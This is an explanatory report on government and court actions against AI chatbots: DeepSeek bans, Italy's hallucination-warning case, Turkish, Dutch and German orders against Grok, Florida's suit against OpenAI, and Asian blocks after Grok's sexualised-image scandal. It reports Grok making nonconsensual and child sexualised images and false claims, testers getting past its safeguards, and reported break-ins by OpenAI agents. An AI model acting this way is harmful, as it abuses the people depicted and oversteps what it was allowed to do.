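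These governments were mainly worried about what Chinese law might force DeepSeek to do with official information. A developer can translate a privacy policy or stop sending prompts to a particular company, as DeepSeek did in South Korea, but it can't change its home country's laws. This may be why government-device bans tend to last. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek almost 18 months after the first state bans.

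Australia treats American chatbots more leniently than DeepSeek. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* advises government agencies on staff access to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and tells them to adapt the advice to their own risks.

Sweden has gone further. In October 2026, its government offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude for the prime minister's staff and the ministries, and anyone who tries to open either chatbot is redirected to Microsoft's Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The offices had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and extra security measures.

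The offices evidently wanted control over where the information went and did not object to the models themselves, since some officials can still use both chatbots through the offices' internal platform, Intric. Other Swedish agencies had similar concerns. The tax agency and the board that runs state youth homes and addiction care have also introduced blocks, and the debt enforcement authority was considering one in October, according to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* reports that an internal check at the transport administration had found staff entering sensitive information into ten AI tools.

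The US government has also restricted an American chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The health department told its staff to use other chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini (Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*). A federal judge in California then blocked the designation, and by early April agencies were telling staff they could log back in to Claude (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). A government has wide freedom to choose its own software, but a court may still intervene when the government publicly labels a supplier a security risk.

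### The Italian case about false answers

None of the measures so far depended on what DeepSeek told its users. New York came closest, because Hochul mentioned censorship by a foreign government as well as surveillance. DeepSeek's chatbot avoids some subjects politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but the Italian and South Korean privacy authorities did not cite this in their cases.

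AGCM's consumer-law case did concern the chatbot's answers, but it focused on how DeepSeek warned users that they could contain false or invented information, known as hallucinations. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, sets out the allegations. DeepSeek's chat window allegedly carried only a short notice in English that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only", even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, registration and login pages had no warning. The terms of use did say that answers might contain errors, but they were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the link.

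Italian consumer law forbids companies from misleading people into commercial decisions they would not otherwise make. AGCM argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competing chatbot was such a decision, even though DeepSeek is free. Without a clear warning, people might choose it because they wrongly believed they could fully rely on it, and then act on what it told them about their health, money or legal problems.

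AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025 and at first got no response from DeepSeek. It published the notice in its bulletin in June, and in August DeepSeek asked to see the file. The company then hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments. On 16 December AGCM made them binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

DeepSeek promised to make these changes within 90 days:

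- a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies;
- a similar notice on the registration page;
- an extra warning within answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- a full Italian translation of the terms of use, which users with an Italian internet address would see automatically;
- training for its staff in Italian consumer law;
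- technical work to reduce the number of false answers.

If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the business for up to 30 days. A fine might be hard to collect from a company with no office outside China, but the commitments were fairly easy to keep, since most required only some Italian text and changes to a few web pages.

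The technical promise is the most ambitious and the hardest to enforce. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which contains the company's offer, describes three stages. Before training, DeepSeek filters unreliable material out of its data. It then trains the model further on specially written questions and answers, using a scoring system that penalises invented information. Finally, it lets the chatbot search the web and favours authoritative sources.

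AGCM praised this part of the offer, but the document gives no target for the rate of false answers and no test to measure it. It also describes many of the measures as already taken. AGCM can easily check whether a warning appears on a page, but would struggle to show that DeepSeek had not tried hard enough to improve its model.

AGCM also pursued cases similar to DeepSeek's against the French developer Mistral and against Nova AI, an app that gives users access to several chatbots, and announced on 30 April 2026 that it had closed them. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), permanent warnings in Italian now appear below the chat windows. The decision does not bind other developers, but Cordone (2026), in *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reads it as clear guidance on the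 kind of warning that AGCM considers effective.

Italian authorities did not coordinate well over DeepSeek. AGCOM, which enforces the Digital Services Act in Italy, refused to give AGCM an opinion because it thought the matter fell under that law and therefore within its own powers. AGCM disagreed and went ahead. More strangely, AGCM requires DeepSeek to show warnings to Italian users whose personal data the Garante has forbidden it to process. AGCM mentions in its decision that DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italian stores but does not discuss the Garante's order.

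### Why these orders do not reach copies of the model

DeepSeek offers a chatbot and also publishes open-weight models, which others can download, modify and run. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen noted this when it reported the Italian order. A company in Milan can put a copy on its own server and build a chatbot with it. Users' prompts then go to that server, and DeepSeek need not receive anything or know that the copy exists.

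The Garante's order covers only the data processing that the two DeepSeek companies carry out in the "DeepSeek service". Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for that use, which in this example is the company in Milan. The Garante could investigate that company, but it would need a separate case and separate evidence for each company like it. Removing the app from a store, or reporting it to Apple and Google as Berlin's data protection commissioner did, does not affect these copies either.

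Running the model elsewhere removes some of the reasons for the restrictions, which makes this gap less serious. If a copy runs on a server in Italy and its operator keeps the data there, no prompts go to China or Volcano. The operator can also publish a proper privacy policy and answer to an Italian authority. For the problems that the Garante and the PIPC identified, a well-run local copy may be a better remedy than a ban.

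Problems in the model itself remain wherever it runs. A copy may repeat false statements about people, give the same evasive answers on Chinese politics or contain a hidden flaw. The warnings in AGCM's remedies appear only on DeepSeek's own pages, so another company that offers the model need not show them. If DeepSeek reduces false answers through better training, everyone who downloads its future models may benefit, but existing copies will not change.

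A developer cannot recall a model's files once people have copied them, even if an authority orders it to stop publishing them. A government can still ban the model from computers it controls, as the US Department of Homeland Security did when it extended its order to technology built with DeepSeek's models. Such a ban is hard to enforce if a supplier has modified and renamed the model.

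## What happens when a court is asked to block a chatbot?

In Italy and South Korea, regulators acted first and a court became involved later or not at all, but Turkey's restrictions on Grok began with a judge. On 9 July 2025, the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked, and two months later a Turkish court ordered its whole X account blocked. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands have since ordered companies to stop their AI systems from producing certain statements or images. Those orders leave the service online but require the developer to change it.

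### Turkey's orders against Grok

Grok replies publicly on X when users mention its account, @grok, in a post. In July 2025 some of its Turkish replies insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*. Such insults are crimes in Turkey and carry up to four years in prison. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* traced the replies to a temporary change that removed Grok's filters on politically sensitive topics. Poland complained to the European Commission about the same episode.

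Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and sought an order under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's main internet law. The article lets a judge order online content removed or blocked for reasons that include national security and public order. In urgent cases, the president's office or a ministry can go directly to the communications authority, the BTK, which can block first but must ask a judge for approval within 24 hours. In either case, the BTK passes the order to internet providers and platforms, which have four hours to comply.

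The judge's order covered only the listed posts, though some early reports said that Turkey had banned Grok nationwide. X deleted some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* confirmed that Grok itself remained available there. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary. bianet later wrote that the July investigation had also produced a ban order against Grok as a whole, which nobody carried out. If so, the early reports may have been right that a court had authorised a nationwide ban.

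The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that monitors censorship, disclosed the second order on 11 September 2025. It covered the entire @grok account and again cited national security and public order under Article 8/A. The order had gone to internet providers, but it was unclear which court had issued it, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. X had not yet hidden the account from users in Turkey, despite that headline.

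Internet providers could not easily have hidden @grok without X's help. Connections to X are encrypted, so a provider can see that a customer is visiting X but not which account they are reading. Providers would have had to block all of X.

Even if X had complied with the order, Grok would have remained available in Turkey. People could no longer have consulted @grok in public posts, but bianet noted that the chatbot built into X would still have worked. As of December 2026, there is no sign that X applied the order or that a court withdrew it.

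### The Dutch order against undressing images

On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in pictures. The claimant was Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse. According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), Offlimits had decided that regulators were moving too slowly after the image scandal of January 2026. It applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February and had its judgment five weeks later. The European Commission's case was still open in December.

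xAI and X said they wanted to prevent such images too, so the dispute was about whether their safeguards worked. The ruling, Amsterdam District Court (2026), sets out the evidence. On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make sexual images of real people without their consent. Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, asked for a video of him undressing and received a sexualised video. Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

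The companies replied that they had tried Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X had refused. This did not persuade the judge. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so one refusal proves little. The judge also noticed that the companies said sexual images of children were impossible to generate, but also argued that no one could guarantee full compliance. The companies had never tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such tests are illegal.

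The judge relied on the GDPR for images of real people, since Grok processes personal data when it alters someone's face or body. For child sexual abuse images, which may show people who do not exist, the judge relied on Dutch tort law. xAI argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them.

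The judge ordered that:

- xAI must not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent;
- xAI must not produce or distribute in the Netherlands anything that Dutch law treats as child pornography;
- X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban;
- X Corp, the American company, must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the first ban;
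- all three companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

The orders against the two X companies are potentially the most drastic, because X might have to remove its embedded chatbot altogether if xAI cannot make it safe. The penalties are less drastic. Each company owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day of breach, up to €10 million, so the three together would reach their limit of €30 million after 100 days. By comparison, PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) puts X's estimated advertising revenue for 2025 at $1.25 billion.

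The judge's first ban protects only people who live in the Netherlands, although Offlimits (2026) described the ban as worldwide. Offlimits argues that Grok has no information about where the person in a photograph lives, so xAI can protect Dutch residents only by switching off the undressing function everywhere. That seems right as long as xAI has no way to check. Geoblocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in Texas could still use the function on a photo of a woman who lives in Utrecht.

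This was an interim ruling, and the standard of proof helped Offlimits. It only had to show reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not how often they failed, and it did so with a handful of examples. As of December 2026, there is no known appeal or payment of penalties. That may mean that xAI fixed the problem, or that nobody has tested Grok thoroughly enough to prove a breach.

In Britain, Labour MP Jess Asato is seeking a similar order. In July 2026 she asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after the chatbot produced sexualised images of her, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). No ruling is known yet.

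### German orders against false statements

German courts have forbidden particular false claims. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for Campact, a campaigning association, after @grok posted that Campact received public money. xAI must ensure that Grok no longer makes this claim, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. The court took the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. It did not rely merely on Grok being available in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. That makes it harder for claimants to sue in a country that has little to do with the dispute.

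A Munich court went further in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May. It forbade a company to repeat a list of allegations about a business, including that the business ran scams and had links with certain other firms. The allegations had appeared in an AI summary above a search engine's results, according to the text published by Gesetze Bayern (2026). Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000. The court can also order the detention of its managers for up to six months, a penalty the Amsterdam ruling did not include.

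To obey such an order, a developer can filter the chatbot's answers, correct the sources it searches, or stop it from discussing the subject, much as OpenAI did with some people's details after the Italian order. The developer cannot simply delete a sentence from the model, because the model generates each answer afresh and may express the same claim in other words. Stopping the chatbot from discussing the subject protects the claimant, but it may also prevent users from getting accurate information.

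### Florida's request to restrict ChatGPT

Florida wants a court to change much more about a chatbot than one type of answer. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The suit's ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The main consumer-protection claim is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe, even for children, while hiding serious risks. Florida also alleges that OpenAI collected personal information from children under 13 without checking their ages.

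OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, citing the complaint's mention of a federal law on children's privacy, and Florida asked on 10 July for the case to be sent back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida requested a temporary injunction in Highlands County on 28 September, so the case had evidently returned to state court by then.

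Besides keeping minors off ChatGPT and halting new models until a third party approves their safeguards, the injunction would stop OpenAI from:

- giving the chatbot human attributes;
- advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable;
- encouraging users to keep chatting once it has answered their question.

The Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI’s ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026) gives this list and Florida's reasons for urgency. Florida cited Altman's statement to the UN Security Council a few days earlier that humanity could lose control of AI's future, and reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian health database and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

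The advertising ban follows easily from the legal theory, because a court that finds a safety claim deceptive can order the company to stop making it. The halt to development is much harder to justify on that basis, because OpenAI does not deceive consumers in Florida by training a model it has not released. The break-ins may be good evidence that OpenAI cannot control its agents, but they are a different problem from a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. The judge would also have to decide who counts as an independent third party and what that party should test, with little guidance from consumer law.

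Scribner noted that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI could argue that this makes a complete ban on minors unnecessary. There is no known ruling on Florida's request as of December 2026.

### Does the order reach the cause?

| Order | Example | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block single posts | Ankara, July 2025 | Access in Turkey to about 50 posts | Grok can write the same insult in a new post |
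| Block an account | Turkey, September 2025 | Public exchanges with @grok, if X complies | People can use Grok elsewhere on X |
| Forbid a statement | Hamburg, September 2025 | One false claim about Campact | Grok can make other false claims |
| Forbid a kind of output | Amsterdam, March 2026 | Undressing images and child sexual abuse images | Safeguards may still fail |

Removing a person's insulting post may deter the author from writing another, but a chatbot will produce a similar reply whenever a user asks a similar question, until its developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters. In Turkey, the 50 blocked posts resulted from a change to Grok's filters, and reversing that change probably did more to end the insults than the judge's order. The order may have added to the pressure on xAI, but the company was also facing complaints about Grok's antisemitism and praise for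 Hitler at the time.

Blocking an account covers future posts as well as old ones, but it also removes harmless posts. A block would have removed all of @grok's public answers to stop a small number of insults.

The Amsterdam approach fits a chatbot best because it makes the developer responsible for future output and lets the developer choose the technical solution. Its weakness is that compliance is hard to monitor. Anyone can check whether a post is visible in Turkey, but someone has to keep prompting Grok to find out whether it still undresses people. Offlimits must do this testing itself if it wants to claim the penalties, and it cannot lawfully test for the worst images.

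### The free-expression objection

Courts can use the power to remove abusive content to protect a president from insult, and recent cases in Turkey show that this risk is real. In May 2025 a court order led to the blocking of the X account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's jailed rival, and in July a court fined the journalist Furkan Karabay over posts it considered insulting to the president, according to Global Voices. The government says it needs laws against insulting the president to protect the dignity of the office.

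People who ask a chatbot questions have an interest in its answers, even though the chatbot has no opinions of its own to suppress and Grok's profanities were hardly valuable political speech. A developer that wants to avoid trouble may stop its chatbot from discussing Erdoğan at all, much as DeepSeek's avoids Tiananmen Square, and users would then lose fair criticism along with the abuse.

People usually reply that a court offers protection that a ministry does not, because it gives reasons that others can check and the losing side can appeal. On paper, the Grok orders were better than most Turkish blocking, which happens without a court ruling. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reports that Turkey blocked about 310,000 web addresses in 2024, only 938 of them through court rulings. The BTK ordered most of the other blocks, and the national football federation had some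 50,000 addresses blocked.

The July order partly supports the reply. A judge from a publicly named court issued it, and it listed particular posts, so X and outside lawyers could see what it covered. But the reasons look weak. The authorities complained about insults, while the legal ground was national security and public order, and it is hard to see how a chatbot's rude remarks about Atatürk threatened either.

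The September order does much worse. Nobody outside the process knew which court had made it, and the public learned of it from İFÖD. A post from the Grok account also cited İFÖD's monitoring project as its source. X could presumably have appealed, but a Turkish user who relied on @grok had no published reasoning to challenge and no named court to approach. İFÖD accuses the authorities of a "systematic disregard" for constitutional rulings on blocking, so even a successful appeal might not have changed much.

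In Amsterdam, both sides presented evidence at a hearing, and the court published its full reasons on the day of the judgment. The judge also refused part of what Offlimits wanted from X Corp, because a Dutch court has no power over images of fictional people that circulate abroad. A judge's signature alone does not provide these safeguards, which depend on how a court works in practice.

A dispute in Minnesota suggests that American courts may give developers more protection. A state law in force since 1 August 2026 forbids companies to let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. In September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it. He found that xAI had waited too long to ask for urgent relief and had not shown irreparable harm, according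 to InternetUA's *Суд у США призупинив закон проти ШІ-«роздягання»* (2026).

On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while it considers xAI's appeal. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is not yet clear whether the court thinks the law restricts too much speech. xAI says Grok already has strict safeguards against such images, and the company has begun suing users who get around them.

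## What did Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines obtain by blocking Grok?

Ministries and regulators in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 without first asking a judge. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised better safeguards. X stopped most of the undressing of real people in public posts, but it had announced its first limits before any country blocked Grok, and Grok's own website and app kept producing sexualised images afterwards.

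### The images and the figure of 23,000

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Users asked Grok's account on X to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

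xAI made no public comment for days. Grok's account did post an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, whose ages it put at 12 to 16, but a user had prompted it to write one, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

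These numbers are estimates from a random sample. Sampling error alone puts the figure for children between about 19,000 and 28,000 at the 95% confidence level, but would shift the three million by only about 1%. Mistakes in sorting the images could matter more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI tool to sort them, although SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson as saying the sample was "manually reviewed".

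The definition of a sexualised image was also broad, covering any realistic image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. The 23,000 is an estimate of how many of these images showed people who looked clearly under 18. It is not a count of children, since the same child can appear in several images. A court would not necessarily treat every image as child sexual abuse material.

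CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell which images showed real people, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. Some cases were clear enough, such as a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok altered to put her in a bikini. The estimate also leaves out anything people made privately on Grok's website or app.

The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised images of women, which is close to CCDH's figure of almost two million. The best evidence on consent is a smaller study of the requests by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. According to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed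 or added.

### What each country blocked, and on what terms it relented

X first responded by threatening its users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson told reporters in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. This considerably reduced the number of images, but paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images.

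Indonesia's communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered the block on 10 January. The legal basis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* (2026), was a 2020 ministerial regulation whose Article 9 requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The ministry also summoned X's officials, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government was cutting access to the "Grok application", in a statement reproduced by the Indonesian parliament's library (Perpustakaan DPR, 2026).

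Indonesia kept its block longest. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) listed it among the countries that had restored access by 26 January, but the ministry announced a conditional return only on 1 February. X Corp had sent the minister a letter about its safeguards, which RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) summarises as stronger technical protection, limits on some features, revised policies and a procedure for handling incidents. There is no known public copy of the letter. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision, promised that the ministry would keep testing X's claims after Grok returned and could suspend it again.

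Malaysia gave more warning. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded safeguards against content that would break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene and grossly offensive material (TechNode Global, 2026). In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images (Michigan Public, 2026). This is a poor safeguard because Grok publishes an image before anyone can report it. On 11 January the MCMC told internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms until "effective safeguards" were in place.

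On 13 January the MCMC said it would also take legal action against both companies, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). Three days later it issued further guidance requiring them to set up thorough content moderation and security. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January and told parliament the next day that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit images, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Fahmi also reported 17 complaints about Grok, including official complaints, police reports and tags on social media.

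The MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January. Its stated reason was that X had "confirmed" that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Vibes quoted it as relying on "clarifications and initial confirmations". The MCMC promised to keep monitoring Grok, but it is not known to have published the measures or any test of them.

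The Philippines acted under its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. On 16 January its technology department asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok nationwide within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). The department also cited the law against child pornography, and an official said Grok could return once safeguards were in place, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*.

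The Philippines ended its block on 21 January, after xAI pledged to stop deepfakes and explicit content, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Before the block ended, several Philippine agencies jointly ran their own check, which Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) calls a technical assessment. Renato Paraiso of the country's cybercrime centre said he was "satisfied" with the safeguards. But there is no known account of which prompts the agencies tried, which version of Grok they tested, or how often it refused.

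The Philippine block also failed to cover Grok inside X, where the scandal had happened. It applied only to Grok's standalone platform and website, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI*. Malaysia's block probably had the same gap, because the MCMC gave its order to internet providers, which, as in Turkey, cannot block one function inside X without blocking all of X. The MCMC later described the measure, however, as a restriction on the Grok application on X. Indonesia's announcement doesn't make clear whether its block covered Grok inside X.

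Blocking Grok's website and app still had some value. By 7 January, *WIRED* had found that they produced far more graphic images than Grok did on X, including some violent ones, according to Kotaku. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reported. The Philippine government, at least, blocked the website and app, where people used Grok privately, and left X to deal with Grok's public side.

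### What India and California did without a block

India's information technology ministry sent X a notice on 2 January, eight days before the first block. According to News On AIR (2026), the ministry accused X of not following the Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules. It demanded the removal of obscene content and a report within 72 hours, a deadline it later extended to 7 January.

The ministry found X's first reply inadequate. On 11 January, government sources told the press that X had accepted its mistake, promised to obey Indian law, blocked around 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts, according to LexisNexis (2026). These are the only figures that any of the Asian governments obtained, though they come from unnamed officials. Removing posts and accounts does not stop Grok from making more images, and 3,500 is very few compared with three million sexualised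 images worldwide.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a letter two days later. He demanded that it stop creating or helping to create sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter was public from the first day and cited specific articles of California's civil and criminal law. Bonta would have needed a court to enforce it. The investigation has no known outcome as of December 2026.

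### Did the blocks cause the changes?

| Date (2026) | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India sends a notice | |
| 3 January | Malaysia sends its first notice | |
| 7 January | Indonesia announces an investigation | |
| 8–9 January | Malaysia sends its second notice | X limits Grok's image tools to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | X has promised India to obey its law, according to officials there |
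| 13 January | Malaysia announces legal action | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X bars all users from having Grok undress real people in photographs on X |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok; California and Malaysia send further demands | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block; Malaysia's minister meets X | xAI has pledged safeguards to the Philippines |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | X has confirmed its safeguards to Malaysia |
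| 1 February | Indonesia allows a conditional return | X has sent Indonesia a letter setting out its measures |

The blocks cannot have caused the limit to paying users, because the limit came first. By then India and Malaysia had sent X notices, Indonesia was investigating, and the images had caused outrage in many countries.

The important change came on 14 January, and the blocks may have contributed to it. X barred Grok worldwide from altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It also stopped Grok from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. This geoblocking suggests that X was considering national laws, but X did not name the places, so it is unclear whether Indonesia and Malaysia were among them.

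But X faced several other pressures that week. Ofcom had opened its investigation on 12 January, and the British government had threatened to ban X. Malaysia had announced legal action, and California's investigation became public on the day of the change. All of this happened within five days, so the dates alone cannot show how much any one government contributed to the change.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of about 20,000 images sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A paywall would reduce the number of images but need not change the share that were sexualised, so X had probably begun to filter requests by about the time it announced the new rule, in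 the days just after the first two blocks. The blocks may have prompted this, but the other explanations fit the timing equally well.

The Philippine block came too late to have caused X's new limits. Officials announced it hours after X had published them, and Paraiso dismissed X's pledge as irrelevant to the decision, according to Newswav's *PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. Five days later the government accepted a pledge from xAI, relying also on its own assessment. Neither X nor xAI is known to have announced a new restriction in those five days. The Philippines seems to have obtained an assurance, a chance to inspect the safeguards, and perhaps an unannounced adjustment.

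Malaysia provides the strongest evidence that blocking works. Two notices had produced only a reply that users could report bad images, but ten days after the block, X's representatives met with a minister. Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher at the National University of Singapore, saw the blocks as a sign that governments were losing patience with companies that release a product first and fix it later, according to Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*. But India obtained much the same promise faster and without a block. India is a far larger country, so a notice from its government may carry more weight with X than one from Malaysia's.

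### Grok after access returned

The new rule worked fairly well where it applied. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover the website or the standalone app. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, had made of people who appeared to be minors. It reported the images to French regulators.

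Reuters ran the clearest test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented, and often added that those people were shy or had been abused.

- Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.
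- On 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%.

The drop between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests, so developers can evidently build chatbots that refuse them.

The Reuters results make the governments' confidence look premature, but they do not prove that X misled Malaysia or the Philippines. None of the reporters was in either country, and Grok may have refused the same prompts there because of X's geoblocking. Reuters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, the kind of image that Fahmi had told parliament was no longer possible. Still, a safeguard that works only in some countries lets someone elsewhere use Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo. A regulator in Kuala Lumpur or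 Manila could have run 50 prompts in an afternoon and published the results.

Sexualised AI images and videos kept appearing well after January. In March, Grok still produced a sexualised video when Offlimits tested it for the Amsterdam case. That spring, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X in a single month, in a review reproduced by NBC News Clone. In June, *WIRED* checked hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some of people who had not consented, according to Social Media Today. xAI removed the links that *WIRED* had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Nobody counted the failed requests, so these reviews do not show how often Grok refused.

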